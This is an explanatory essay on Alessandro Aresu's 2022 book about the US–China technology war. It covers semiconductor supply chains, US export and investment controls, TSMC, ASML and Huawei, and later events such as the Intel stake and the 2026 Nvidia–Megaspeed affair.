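# Alessandro Aresu's "Il dominio del XXI secolo" (2022) on the US–China technology war

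## What is the book about, and what is the "invisible war"?

*Il dominio del XXI secolo. Cina, Stati Uniti e la guerra invisibile sulla tecnologia* ("The Dominion of the 21st Century: China, the United States and the Invisible War over Technology") is a book by the Italian writer Alessandro Aresu, published in 2022 by Feltrinelli of Milan. It is about the rivalry between the United States and China over advanced technology, above all semiconductors, the chips that process and store information in phones, cars, data centres and fighter jets. Aresu follows the rivalry through supply chains, the many firms, often in several countries, that contribute to one finished product. His main claim is that national security has become the force that shapes the economy, so governments increasingly decide which companies may trade with or invest in one another.

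The "invisible war" of the subtitle is technological rather than military. An official refuses a licence or blocks a company purchase, and a factory on another continent goes without a machine it needs. Reviewing the book for the Italian magazine Doppiozero, Perulli (2023), in *Cina-Usa*, observed that Aresu writes about technological war throughout but never treats a direct military clash as his scenario. Perulli contrasted this with a memorandum in which an American general, Michael Minihan, had just named 2025 as a possible date for real fighting.

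In *Jensenmania*, Aresu (2024) recalls working on the book around the start of 2022. He had therefore chosen his subject well before the best-known act of the chip war, the broad export controls that the US government introduced on 7 October 2022. These require a government licence to export certain advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. His recollection does not establish whether he finished the book before the controls came out, so it would be rash to read the book as either a forecast of them or a commentary on them.

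### The author and his series

Aresu trained as a philosopher of law. As a student he met Lucio Caracciolo, editor of the Italian geopolitical journal Limes, and he later became its scientific adviser. He also served on the staff of Mario Draghi, Italy's prime minister from 2021 to 2022, and continued to work on universities, research and technology under the next government. *Le de-risking et les chaînes d'approvisionnement technologiques* (2023), his working note for the French journal Le Grand Continent, lists him as head of political staff at the Ministry of University and Research. In *Alessandro Aresu*, an interview with the Sardinian newspaper L'Unione Sarda, he called the study of supply chains a natural development of his earlier work on the economy and national security. He said that people who skip it "make abstract discourses".

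That earlier work began with legal texts. In 2018 Aresu and M. Negro published a long analysis of the rules of CFIUS, the US interagency committee that reviews foreign investments in American companies for security risks. He drew on it in *Geopolitica della protezione*, an article for Limes, to describe how the United States was equipping itself for a technological cold war with China.

*Il dominio del XXI secolo* is the second of three books that Aresu described to Reda (2024), in *Geopolitica dell'Intelligenza artificiale*, as a series on political capitalism. He takes the term from Max Weber and uses it for an economy in which political power steers firms and markets. The first book, *Le potenze del capitalismo politico. Stati Uniti e Cina* (La Nave di Teseo, 2020), sets out the concept and applies it to both countries. In a footnote to his 2023 working note, Aresu refers readers to the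 second for the emergence of the technological competition and its main sectors. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms, has the central role in that book. The third, *Geopolitica dell'intelligenza artificiale* (Feltrinelli, 2024), is a business history of artificial intelligence that starts from the same chip supply chain and centres on the American chip designer Nvidia. It has 576 pages, according to New Italian Books' *Geopolitica dell'intelligenza artificiale*. A much shorter book, *La Cina ha vinto* ("China Has Won"), followed in 2025; Giuntini (2026), in *Economia*, described its style as mixing cultivated popular writing with theoretical ambition.

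### Two senses of "invisible"

Aresu told L'Unione Sarda that "invisible", in its first sense, refers to what the naked eye cannot see. Digital life depends on microelectronics, so the United States and China are fighting for control of processes too small to observe directly. His examples are plasma etching and extreme ultraviolet lithography.

Lithography and etching together put a pattern into silicon. In lithography, a machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon disc, or wafer, with a light-sensitive coating. The shorter the wavelength of the light, the finer the lines it can draw. Extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) has a wavelength of about 13.5 nanometres, against 193 for the best machines of the previous type; a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre. Once the coating has hardened or washed away according to the pattern, etching begins. A plasma, which is an electrically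 charged gas, eats into the surface wherever the coating no longer protects it. This leaves trenches and ridges that become parts of transistors, the tiny switches a chip uses to compute. The factory repeats the cycle for each layer. Guidi's *Chip War*, a 2023 guide for the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, gives figures of about 2,300 transistors on a chip in 1971 and 114 billion in 2023.

Aresu also uses "invisible" in another sense, for the companies and individuals "that hardly anyone knows" although they set the direction of the world. The interviewer suggested Morris Chang, the founder of TSMC, as an example, and Aresu agreed, calling him the Messi of microchips. *Dr. Morris Chang*, an Asia Society profile, similarly opens by noting that readers may never have heard of TSMC but probably carry one of its products in a pocket. In 2024 Aresu made the same point about Jeff Williams, an Apple manager.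 He wrote that hardly anyone could identify Williams, although Williams was a guest of honour at the anniversaries of both TSMC and Foxconn, the manufacturer without which there would be no smartphone.

Even Aresu took serious notice of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, only while researching the book, he recalled. He was watching a three-hour video from 2017 in which Chang, for TSMC's thirtieth anniversary, questioned the heads of Qualcomm, ASML, Nvidia and other companies about the future of computing. Until then he had known Nvidia as a maker of graphics cards for video games. Admirers have since crowded round Huang in Taipei, and on 18 June 2024 Nvidia briefly became the most valuable company in the world. This part of the subtitle has therefore dated, at least for the most famous names, but it still fits their suppliers, whose products no consumer buys.

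### The path of a phone chip

Guidi counted more than 1,000 steps in the production of a chip, spread over 70 countries, with 300 materials from 16,000 suppliers. A handful of stages matter most in making a smartphone's main processor.

An American company such as Qualcomm designs the chip. Engineers lay out the circuit with specialised software, on which US firms have a near-monopoly. The United States leads in the design of most kinds of chip, and South Korea challenges it only in memory chips, which store a phone's data. Some companies, such as Intel and Samsung, both design and manufacture chips. Qualcomm, Nvidia and AMD design chips and pay other companies to make them.

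The manufacturer needs wafers and very pure chemicals, which are dominated by Asian suppliers, notably the Japanese companies Shin-Etsu Chemical and JSR. It also needs lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines for the finest patterns, and its only supplier of optics is the German company Zeiss. The optics are mirrors rather than lenses because glass absorbs extreme ultraviolet light. A contributor to the French site Souveraine Tech calls them the most perfect mirrors in the world and adds that ASML also depends on American intellectual property, so its monopoly is not wholly European.

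Once the design, materials and machine are ready, a foundry makes the chip. Foundries are companies that manufacture chips designed by other firms, and TSMC is the largest. Chang founded it in 1987 because he saw that many companies had good designs but no capacity to manufacture them. According to Guidi, Taiwan had 92% of the market for the most advanced chips, those the industry labels as smaller than 10 nanometres.

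Workers and machines then cut the finished wafer into separate chips, seal each one in a casing with electrical contacts, and test it. This packaging stage often takes place in Southeast Asia, according to the historian Chris Miller, whose *Chip War* also appeared in 2022. Finally, assembly plants in China put the chip into the phone.

So the United States is strongest at the start of the path and China at the end. In the stages between, firms from the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and Taiwan are hard or impossible to replace. A stage is a chokepoint when so few firms hold it that whoever controls it can cut others off. Miller compared ASML's 100% share of EUV machines with the OPEC countries' 40% share of world oil production. The United States has a gap too, since its share of world semiconductor production fell from 26% in 1995 to 12% by the time Guidi wrote. Neither rival can make an advanced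 phone by itself, and a government that wants to deny chips to the other needs third countries to cooperate.

This also explains why the book gives so much weight to semiconductors. Perulli describes China as the architect of global supply chains, with a growing position in battery minerals, energy and electric cars. Semiconductors are the relative exception. In that industry China, the largest manufacturing country, still depends on others, so American pressure can have the most effect there. The shares given here date from the years around the book's publication. Pierleoni (2025), in *La riconfigurazione della catena del valore globale dei semiconduttori*, finds that the whole chain is undergoing structural change as demand from artificial intelligence grows and governments put economic security first.

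### Statutes, company histories and novels

Aresu told Reda that he approaches the subject in two main ways across the series. One is through legal measures, which include sanctions, controls on investment and exports, and industrial policy. The other is through the firms along the technological supply chains. He named eleven that he had studied closely, including TSMC, ASML, the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, the battery maker CATL and the rocket company SpaceX.

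Perulli retells the legal history from the US National Security Act of 1947 and the Defense Production Act of 1950 to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that cannot receive controlled goods without a licence. One case in the review shows why the legal details matter. The US authorities stopped the Chinese fund Wise Road Capital from buying Magnachip, a chipmaker with its operations in South Korea. Magnachip's link to the United States was largely legal and financial, since it was a Delaware corporation with shares listed in New York. CFIUS can review transactions that involve the United States only in a secondary way, and can do so after the fact.

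Company histories serve a different purpose, which is to explain the terrain on which governments act. *Capitalismes politiques en guerre* (Aresu, de Catheu and Gressani, 2023) describes governments as trying to shape a terrain that companies, laboratories, standards bodies and consumers created, so readers need to understand that terrain first. Aresu's 2023 working note gives a good idea of the sources he reads, although he wrote it after the book. He recommends oral histories and lectures by the industry's engineers and founders, histories of single companies, and reports by trade associations and consultants, which he considers often biased but useful for their data.

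Aresu gives his highest praise to two Taiwanese reporters at Nikkei Asia, Cheng Ting-Fang and Lauly Li. In 2021 they described how Yangtze Memory Technologies, China's leading maker of memory chips, had hundreds of people spend two years tracing the origin of everything in its products and production lines, down to the screws and bearings of the machines. The company also questioned its suppliers' suppliers, because it wanted to know where American sanctions could hurt it. Aresu concludes that the Commerce Department needed no secret intelligence to draw up its 2022 controls and could have relied on Nikkei Asia. He offers no evidence of how the department drew them up. The remark fits his method, since he assumes that most of the important information about this contest is public, but scattered and tedious to collect.

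"Il dominio del XXI secolo" discusses figures from art and literature alongside statutes and factories. Aresu borrows an image from the Japanese film director Hayao Miyazaki, who sees the aeroplane as a beautiful object that people also use to kill. Aresu extends this idea to drones, algorithms and operating systems, and told L'Unione Sarda that civilian and military systems intertwine in almost all high technology. This overlap is part of the book's argument because, if a phone processor and a weapon come out of the same process, a government that wants to restrict the weapon has a reason to restrict the process, and with it a large part of the civilian economy.

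The habit continued in Aresu's next book, *Geopolitica dell'intelligenza artificiale*, where Testoni (2024) found digressions on Machiavelli, Leopardi, Musil and Tolkien. *Il dominio del XXI secolo* closes with Hans Castorp, the hero of Thomas Mann's *The Magic Mountain*, a young engineer from Hamburg who spends seven years in a Swiss sanatorium before coming down into the First World War. In Perulli's account, if Castorp came down today he would find supply chains, sanctions, industrial policies that depend on decisions made elsewhere, and the port of his own city under Chinese control. The claim about the port is an exaggeration, since the Chinese shipping company Cosco sought only a minority stake in one of Hamburg's terminals. Alternatively, Castorp might disappear into a general war, as he does in the novel.

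## Why does Aresu say that national security now governs the economy?

Aresu argues that as the rivalry between the United States and China grows, each government looks harder at anything that could strengthen the other's armed forces. Because civilian and military technology overlap, this scrutiny extends to much of the economy. Officials therefore consider national security when they assess factories, research, investment and consumer products, and they can block a sale for political reasons even when both buyer and seller want it. Perulli cites the US government telling Apple in 2022 not to buy memory chips from Yangtze Memory Technologies.

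Aresu calls this process the enlargement of national security. In his essay for Limes on the "geopolitics of protection", he also gave a technical reason for it. Once appliances, vehicles and public utilities are connected to the internet, attackers can get in through any of them, so equipment that nobody used to regard as critical infrastructure becomes critical. By 2024 he had gone further, telling Reda that national security is the distinctive political feature of the age and that it "devours" politics.

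Aresu thinks events have proved him right, and he names Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Morris Chang, the founder of TSMC, as people who think the same way. This is weaker evidence than he suggests. Sullivan helped design the policy, so his views show that Washington had adopted this reasoning, but not that the rivalry forced it to. American officials already knew that chips went into missiles when China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, yet they let the trade grow.

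Aresu distinguishes the US–China conflict from the Cold War. He told Reda that China is today's manufacturing superpower, which the Soviet Union never was. A government that restricts trade with China therefore disrupts supply chains that its own companies depend on.

### From Weber to political capitalism

Aresu explained in Le Grand Continent (2022) that Max Weber used "political capitalism", or "politically oriented capitalism", for ancient systems that tied political power closely to economic needs. Weber's examples included the financiers of wars and tax farmers, who bought from a ruler the right to collect taxes and kept the surplus. Weber saw modern capitalism as a break with that world, founded on a new kind of rationality. But Aresu argued to Reda that the break did not last. In the twentieth century capitalism encountered large organisations and bureaucracy, and Weber, Sombart and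 Schumpeter were unsure whether the result was still capitalism.

Aresu shares Weber's interest in the balance between political and economic power. Weber's political capitalists used the state to get rich, but Aresu emphasizes how the state uses companies to make itself safer. Both can happen together, and Amazon is a good example from his Limes essay. The company had supplied cloud computing to the CIA under a contract from 2013 and was pursuing a $10 billion Pentagon contract, while its lobbying spending had risen by 400% since 2012. Aresu described its relationship with the American state as a continuous negotiation.

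In China, Aresu wrote, large digital companies need something close to permission from the Communist Party and cannot act without its "umbrella". He wrote that Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, could make semiconductors or retire to the beach, but could not act against the Party's goals. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock market listing of Ma's finance company, Ant Group, days after Ma had criticised them in public.

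Perulli writes that China and the United States are both political capitalisms, the first led by the Communist Party and the second by the military-industrial apparatus. He also finds echoes of Hobbes and Carl Schmitt in the book. Hobbes held that people accept a sovereign's power in exchange for protection, the word Aresu had put in the title of his essay. Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the state of exception, when an emergency suspends ordinary law. Perulli argues that what Schmitt considered exceptional is now normal.

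American export controls support Aresu's argument fairly well. Congress let the main statute behind them lapse in 2001, and until 2018 presidents kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year. Routine licensing therefore depended on a declared emergency for seventeen years. Congress then passed a permanent law, which is awkward for a follower of Schmitt. The officials who block a shipment today are applying statutes and regulations, and a company can look up most of the rules in advance.

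### How the legal tools work

The National Security Act of 1947 created the National Security Council and the CIA and brought the armed services under one secretary of defence. It gave national security a permanent place in the White House but did not regulate companies. The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 after the Korean War broke out, gave the president power over companies. The president can make them fill government orders ahead of private ones and can pay for new production capacity. Since 1988, the act has also let the president block foreign takeovers.

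That power depends on the work of CFIUS. The treasury secretary chairs the committee, which President Ford created by executive order in 1975 after Congress had commissioned a study of foreign investment. Buyer and seller usually notify the committee of a planned deal, and it can also call in deals that nobody notified. It can impose conditions or order the parties to wait, but only the president can prohibit a deal. Perulli writes that CFIUS itself can block any investment. This overstates its formal power, though in practice companies often give up once they learn that the committee will recommend a ban. A 2018 law extended its reach from takeovers to some minority stakes in companies that hold critical technology, infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

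The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is broader and blunter. It lets the president declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad, and then freeze property and forbid transactions. Congress exempted personal communications and "informational materials" such as books and films.

Export controls cover software and know-how as well as goods, and whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. The Entity List names specific buyers, so even fairly ordinary American products may need a licence when sold to them. For some buyers the rules also cover goods made abroad with American tools or software, which lets Washington stop a Taiwanese factory from filling a Chinese order. Washington can also bargain over licences. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government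 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences, though the payment would not reduce any security risk the chips posed.

China has built its own tools, including the list of "unreliable entities" that Perulli mentions. In February 2023, the commerce ministry added the American arms makers Lockheed Martin and Raytheon to the list because they had sold weapons to Taiwan.

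### Broadcom, Magnachip and TikTok

Perulli dates the acceleration of American measures from 2018, and his first example is Broadcom's attempt to buy Qualcomm. Broadcom, a chip company then based in Singapore, had offered about $117 billion. CFIUS worried that Broadcom would cut Qualcomm's research spending and so leave Huawei to lead the development of 5G mobile networks, even though Broadcom was not Chinese and the deal would not have passed any factory or secret to China. President Trump prohibited the takeover in March 2018, while Qualcomm's board was still resisting it and before its shareholders had voted. The case strongly supports Aresu's argument because the government treated a private company's future research budget as a security asset.

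The Magnachip case shows that the same process can stop a deal without a presidential order, even when the company has few American ties. Magnachip agreed to a $1.4 billion offer from Wise Road Capital in March 2021, and the companies did not at first notify CFIUS. The committee asked for a filing and ordered them to wait. That summer it told them it had found security risks, and in December they abandoned the deal.

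Trump tried to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, in 2020, using IEEPA. Federal judges suspended the bans, largely because the act exempts informational materials, which include videos. Perulli, writing in early 2023, reported that the courts had made the orders ineffective. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that required TikTok's parent, ByteDance, to sell the American business or lose access to app stores and web hosting. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously in January 2025, accepting the government's concern about the data that TikTok collects on Americans.

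Trump, who was back in office and had come to like the app, declined to enforce the law. He repeatedly postponed the deadline until ByteDance moved the American business into a joint venture in January 2026. The software company Oracle and the investors Silver Lake and MGX took 15% each, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. A security law that Congress had passed and the Supreme Court had upheld therefore went unenforced for a year because the president wanted a deal. Politics overrode the market, as one would expect from Aresu's argument, but it also overrode national security, at least as Congress had defined it.

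The two political capitalisms look least alike in their courts. The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi sued when the Pentagon put it on a blacklist of alleged military companies, and a federal judge suspended the listing in March 2021. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not allow a president to impose tariffs, which removed the legal basis for many of Trump's. Neither an American company in Beijing nor Jack Ma has had any comparable remedy, because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party.

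American courts also have limits. A statute bars them from reviewing a president's decision to block a foreign takeover, although an appeals court held in 2014 that the buyer must at least see the unclassified evidence. Roughly, judges stop a president who exceeds what Congress has authorised and defer when Congress has legislated clearly on security. A company in a dispute with the American state can often invoke a law, go to a judge or seek help from a rival branch of government. Aresu's term captures what the two systems have in common, but it makes this difference easy to miss.

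### Industrial policy and the Intel stake

Governments can also build up industries, and here China moved first. In his Limes essay, Aresu analyzes a 2014 speech by Xi Jinping to scientists and engineers. Xi said that China could guarantee its economic and military security only if it mastered key technologies itself, and that it could not remain a technological appendage of other states. Aresu connects this to the Party's principle of civil-military fusion, under which commercial advances also serve the armed forces. He sees the same logic in Made in China 2025, the industrial plan that Beijing announced in 2015. The plan covered ten industries and aimed for Chinese suppliers to provide 70% of core components and materials by 2025. State-backed funds bought shares in chip companies to help meet that target.

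The American response was narrower. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion in subsidies for semiconductor factories, plus a 25% tax credit for investment in them. The Commerce Department negotiated terms with each company that applied. Recipients had to promise not to expand advanced chip production in China for ten years, but the act set no quota for American components, and the government took no shares in the companies.

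That changed in August 2025. Trump first demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over past investments in Chinese companies. The two men met, and within about two weeks the government had agreed to take roughly 10% of Intel. It paid $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share, using grants already awarded to Intel but not yet paid, some of them from a programme to make chips for the military. The government took no board seat, but it got the right to buy more shares if Intel gave up majority control of its factories.

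The US government's stake in Intel came three years after Aresu's book and fits its main claim well, since the United States had adopted state shareholding, a method Americans used to criticise in China. There was a real security case for the stake, because Intel is the only American-owned company that tries to make the most advanced processors in the United States, but in public Trump boasted mainly about how much the shares were worth. Like the tax farmers Weber described, the government was turning political power into income, although here the state itself collected the money.

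### Nvidia, Megaspeed and two opposed forces

Aresu gave the market more weight in a November 2026 interview with the Italian site Formiche, *Chip, AI e sicurezza nazionale* (Conte, 2026). He said that two contradictory forces drive the contest: the enlargement of national security and the interdependence of markets. In his view, a country governed by security alone cannot produce as much innovation and wealth as it wants, but if the market alone governs, someone will exploit it politically, because the world is never flat. This account is more careful than saying that security devours politics, but it is also harder to prove wrong, since a new restriction confirms one force and a relaxation confirms the other.

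A scandal at Nvidia prompted the interview. Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, rents out the computing power of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, including to Chinese customers. The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 on suspicion of diverting restricted chips to China. According to an official timeline reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and the Justice Department later took over a criminal investigation. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Megaspeed maintains inspections found no violations, and that Nvidia has said an inquiry debunked the diversion claims.

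The Megaspeed scandal became a crisis when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to a relationship with Alice Huang, a former head of the company who is not related to him. The New York Times had reported that American intelligence agencies believed she was passing information to Beijing. China's embassy called the allegations smears, and the Justice Department said it had reached no conclusion about whether she was a spy. Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about servers, but Greenwood and Cameron (2026) note in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that its inquiry into her does not concern espionage.

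Jensen Huang resigned in the second week of November. On 17 November Nvidia's chairman said that the board did not intend to bring him back, but on 23 November, with the criminal investigation of Megaspeed still open, the board voted unanimously to reinstate him. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) quotes Trump's explanation: "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." Nvidia's shares opened 33% higher. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a statement in which Nvidia said it had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and was confident that Huang's return posed no national security risk.

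Conte asked whether the stability of Wall Street had become a reason of state. Aresu said it had, and that the structure of industry mattered too. An Nvidia system combines the work of hundreds of companies directly and thousands indirectly, some of them Chinese. Huang personally negotiates with the Taiwanese and Korean suppliers, and without him the system would currently break down. Aresu called this dependence on one person the sort of vulnerability that intelligence services look for. He may be right, but Huang was away for less than two weeks, too short a time to show whether anyone else could do the job.

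He also thought the affair showed a bitter fight between American "hawks" and "doves" over China, and the record supports him. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing during a fragile trade truce. If so, officials had a security tool and chose not to use it, for the sake of trade and diplomacy.

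Congress was less accommodating than the White House. Two Republican-led House committees questioned Huang for twelve hours on 1 December. According to Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026), he said that he did not believe Alice Huang was a spy and that Nvidia had complied with export law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee complained in *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) that he could not recall how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or why it had stopped selling them. A Chinese legislature would probably not question an executive whom Xi had just restored to his post.

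The American political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman would probably object to treating security and interdependence as opposites. In *The Weaponized World Economy*, published in Foreign Affairs, they argue that the United States has spent more than two decades turning the control points of the global economy into weapons, and that other powers can now do the same. In their view, interdependence gives a government its leverage, because nobody can cut off a country that buys nothing from abroad. Aresu's own work on supply chains suggests the same, so the two forces he describes probably reinforce each other as well as conflict.

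A new export rule that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November restricts remote access to advanced American chips, so that Chinese companies cannot rent in Malaysia the chips they are not allowed to buy. Seminerio (2026) writes in *Chiusa la stalla, i chip torneranno a casa?* that foreign data centres now need an American licence to lease significant computing power to Chinese customers. Those that already do so have 90 days to get a licence or drop the customer. Within days, the Malaysian branch of Damac, a Dubai data centre operator that serves Alibaba, had given up its deposit on a $49 million land deal. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company whose largest Chinese customer is ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its customers by mid-2027. Smuggling is harder to regulate. Seminerio cites an Institute for Progress estimate that it supplies about 22% of China's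 AI computing capacity this year, and until now the United States has had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia.

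## What do TSMC, ASML and Huawei show about power over supply chains?

TSMC and ASML hold the two most important chokepoints for advanced chips, and Huawei is the company American officials have tried hardest to cut off from both.

### TSMC: a victim of its own success

Aresu recounts Morris Chang's life in a 2022 essay for the Italian magazine Civiltà delle Macchine. Chang was born in Ningbo in 1931 and grew up during the war with Japan and the Chinese civil war. In 1949 he left to study in the United States, first at Harvard and then at MIT. He failed to get into a doctoral programme and took a job in the young semiconductor industry. He spent twenty-five years at Texas Instruments, which paid for his studies at Stanford but never made him chief executive, which Aresu attributes to his Chinese origins. By 1984 he was in New York in a largely ceremonial job.

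Taiwan's government then hired Chang to run its main technology institute, where he worked out the foundry model. The American engineer Carver Mead had proposed that some companies should design chips and others make them. Chang knew that Taiwan would struggle to enter such a competitive industry, and he concluded that manufacturing was its only realistic way in.

Larger foundries have an advantage under this model. A foundry that sells no chips of its own does not compete with its customers, so rivals such as Nvidia and AMD can both trust it with their designs. Their combined orders pay for factories that neither could fill alone. Each generation of factory costs more than the last, and the foundry with the most orders can best afford the next one. It also gets the most practice at reducing faulty chips, which attracts more orders. Aresu adds that TSMC secured its lead in this century by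 partnering with Apple and investing in the EUV technology that ASML was developing.

Aresu told L'Unione Sarda that Taiwan had become a victim of this success, because the world cannot depend so heavily on a place with an uncertain political status. In the essay, he describes a West that feels poorer, looks at Chang's wealth and begins to see a risk. Governments talk of "friend-shoring", or moving supply chains to friendly countries, and Aresu remarks that Carl Schmitt would have enjoyed seeing trade divided into friends and enemies.

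The risk has since entered military planning. Kumar (2026), in *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource*, writes that the United States has considered evacuating TSMC's engineers if China invades. He also cites 2024 reports that ASML can disable its EUV machines remotely, and that the Dutch government tested the idea in simulations of an invasion. If the remote shutdown works, China could capture the factories but not run them, and everyone else would lose them too.

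Dependence on TSMC has grown since Aresu's warning. The research firm TrendForce put the company's share of the foundry market at a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026), up from a little over half in mid-2022. Samsung came second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, according to the same data (蘇, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, 2026). These are revenue shares, so they partly reflect the high prices TSMC can charge for advanced chips.

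### What Arizona changes

Perulli wrote in February 2023 that all the recent attempts to bring manufacturing back to America had failed. This judgement was early, because TSMC had not yet opened its first factory in Phoenix, Arizona. The factory has been making 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, with yields (the share of chips that work) comparable to those in Taiwan, according to City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. Many sceptics had expected American yields to be worse. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that the factory now contributes to profits. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026.

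TSMC's plans for Arizona have grown much faster than its output there. The company first intended to spend $12 billion and now intends to spend $265 billion. On 4 December 2026 it broke ground on a fifth factory, and Trump announced at the ceremony that the total had reached $365 billion. KSEV Radio's *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026) reports that the company corrected him the same day because he had counted the same $100 billion twice.

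Schedules have slipped as well. In December 2022 TSMC (2022) expected its second Arizona factory to start making 3-nanometre chips in 2026. According to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), the current target for volume production is the second half of 2027, and the fifth factory has no public production date. Intel's schedule has slipped further, and Pierleoni reports that its $28 billion project in Ohio will not be complete until 2030 or 2031. Pierleoni also cites a forecast that the American chip industry could fail to fill 67,000 jobs by 2030 for lack of graduates.

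Perulli's claim is therefore wrong today, at least for TSMC, but Arizona has not ended the dependence he was writing about. The United States is becoming somewhat less dependent on Taiwan while relying more on TSMC. The company began earning revenue from 2-nanometre chips in the second quarter of 2026, when it was still making 4-nanometre chips, two generations older, in Phoenix. Advanced processors also need packaging, and TSMC only started early work on its first Arizona packaging plant this year. When Nvidia presented its first Arizona-made wafer for AI chips in October 2025, the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

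Politics and the market probably both contributed to TSMC's latest $100 billion investment in the United States, though it is hard to tell how much each mattered. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) attributes the investment to the January 2026 trade deal between the United States and Taiwan. In the same release, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, attributes it to strong demand from American customers. With so many orders, TSMC would want more factories somewhere, and American pressure helps to explain why it is building so many of them in a desert where it had no supply chain.

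### ASML and the licence for SMIC

ASML began working on EUV in the 1990s, and chipmakers did not use it for volume production until about 2019. Its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, gave up before then. The machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego builds the light source, the German company Trumpf makes the laser and Zeiss makes the mirrors. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought shares in ASML and paid for some of its research; TSMC put in about €1.1 billion. A newcomer would have to reproduce both the machine and this group of suppliers, and find customers willing to wait.

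Perulli writes that the United States induced ASML not to export these machines to SMIC, the foundry China's leaders had pinned their hopes on. This account leaves out the Dutch government, which made the decision. SMIC ordered a machine in 2018, and the Dutch government granted an export licence. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials had looked for a way to block the sale directly, but American parts made up less than 25% of the machine's value, the threshold for applying US law, so they lobbied the Dutch. When Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House in July 2019, they gave his delegation an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The licence had just expired, and the Dutch government did not renew it.

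The United States influenced ASML through the Dutch government, an ally that could have refused to cooperate. ASML did not turn away its customer by choice, and the United States had no legal power to compel it.

The next dispute concerned older machines that use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). By exposing the same layer several times, a factory can use these machines to draw finer lines than a single exposure allows, though this is slower and produces more faulty chips. The Dutch government began requiring licences for the most capable DUV models in September 2023. The United States extended its own controls to some less capable models that October, and the Dutch took over the licensing of those in September 2024. Chinese factories bought what they could in the meantime, and China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024.

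China has meanwhile tried to build its own machines. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, reports that China has begun producing immersion machines, the better type of DUV. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts output at five machines a year, against 130 for ASML.

A Chinese EUV machine is further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype that could generate EUV light. According to James, it had still not made a chip by August 2026. In October the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a light source and claimed that 90% of its parts were Chinese. Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that it produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production. The industry has long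 treated about 250 watts as the minimum for a commercial machine.

*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts who spoke to the Korea Herald doubted China could build a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspected that the announcements were partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions were pointless. He recalled a Chinese DUV machine that had caused a stir a few years earlier, and said he had yet to hear of it in mass production. South Korea's chip industry competes with China's, so its experts have an interest in the matter, but a more than sixteenfold difference in power is still a large gap.

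### Huawei and the foreign-made chip

Perulli describes Huawei as a company with 195,000 employees in 170 countries and mentions its place on the Entity List, but he leaves out the most damaging change, which came a year after the listing.

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to sell it parts or software. TSMC could still make Huawei-designed phone processors in Taiwan and ship them to China without a US licence, because they were not American products and contained little American material.

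In May 2020 the department began to consider how a chip was made as well as what was in it. TSMC's production lines included American machines for tasks such as etching and inspection, and no advanced foundry could do without them. A foundry using these machines now needed an American licence to deliver chips made to a Huawei design, even though both the factory and the buyer were outside the United States. Huawei could still buy standard chips designed by other companies, so in August the department extended the rule to those as well.

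TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei and made its last shipments in September 2020. Huawei had provided about 14% of TSMC's revenue in 2019, but other customers quickly took up the capacity and TSMC's sales grew by a quarter in 2020. Enforcing the American rule therefore cost TSMC almost nothing, though a foundry with idle factories might have resisted harder.

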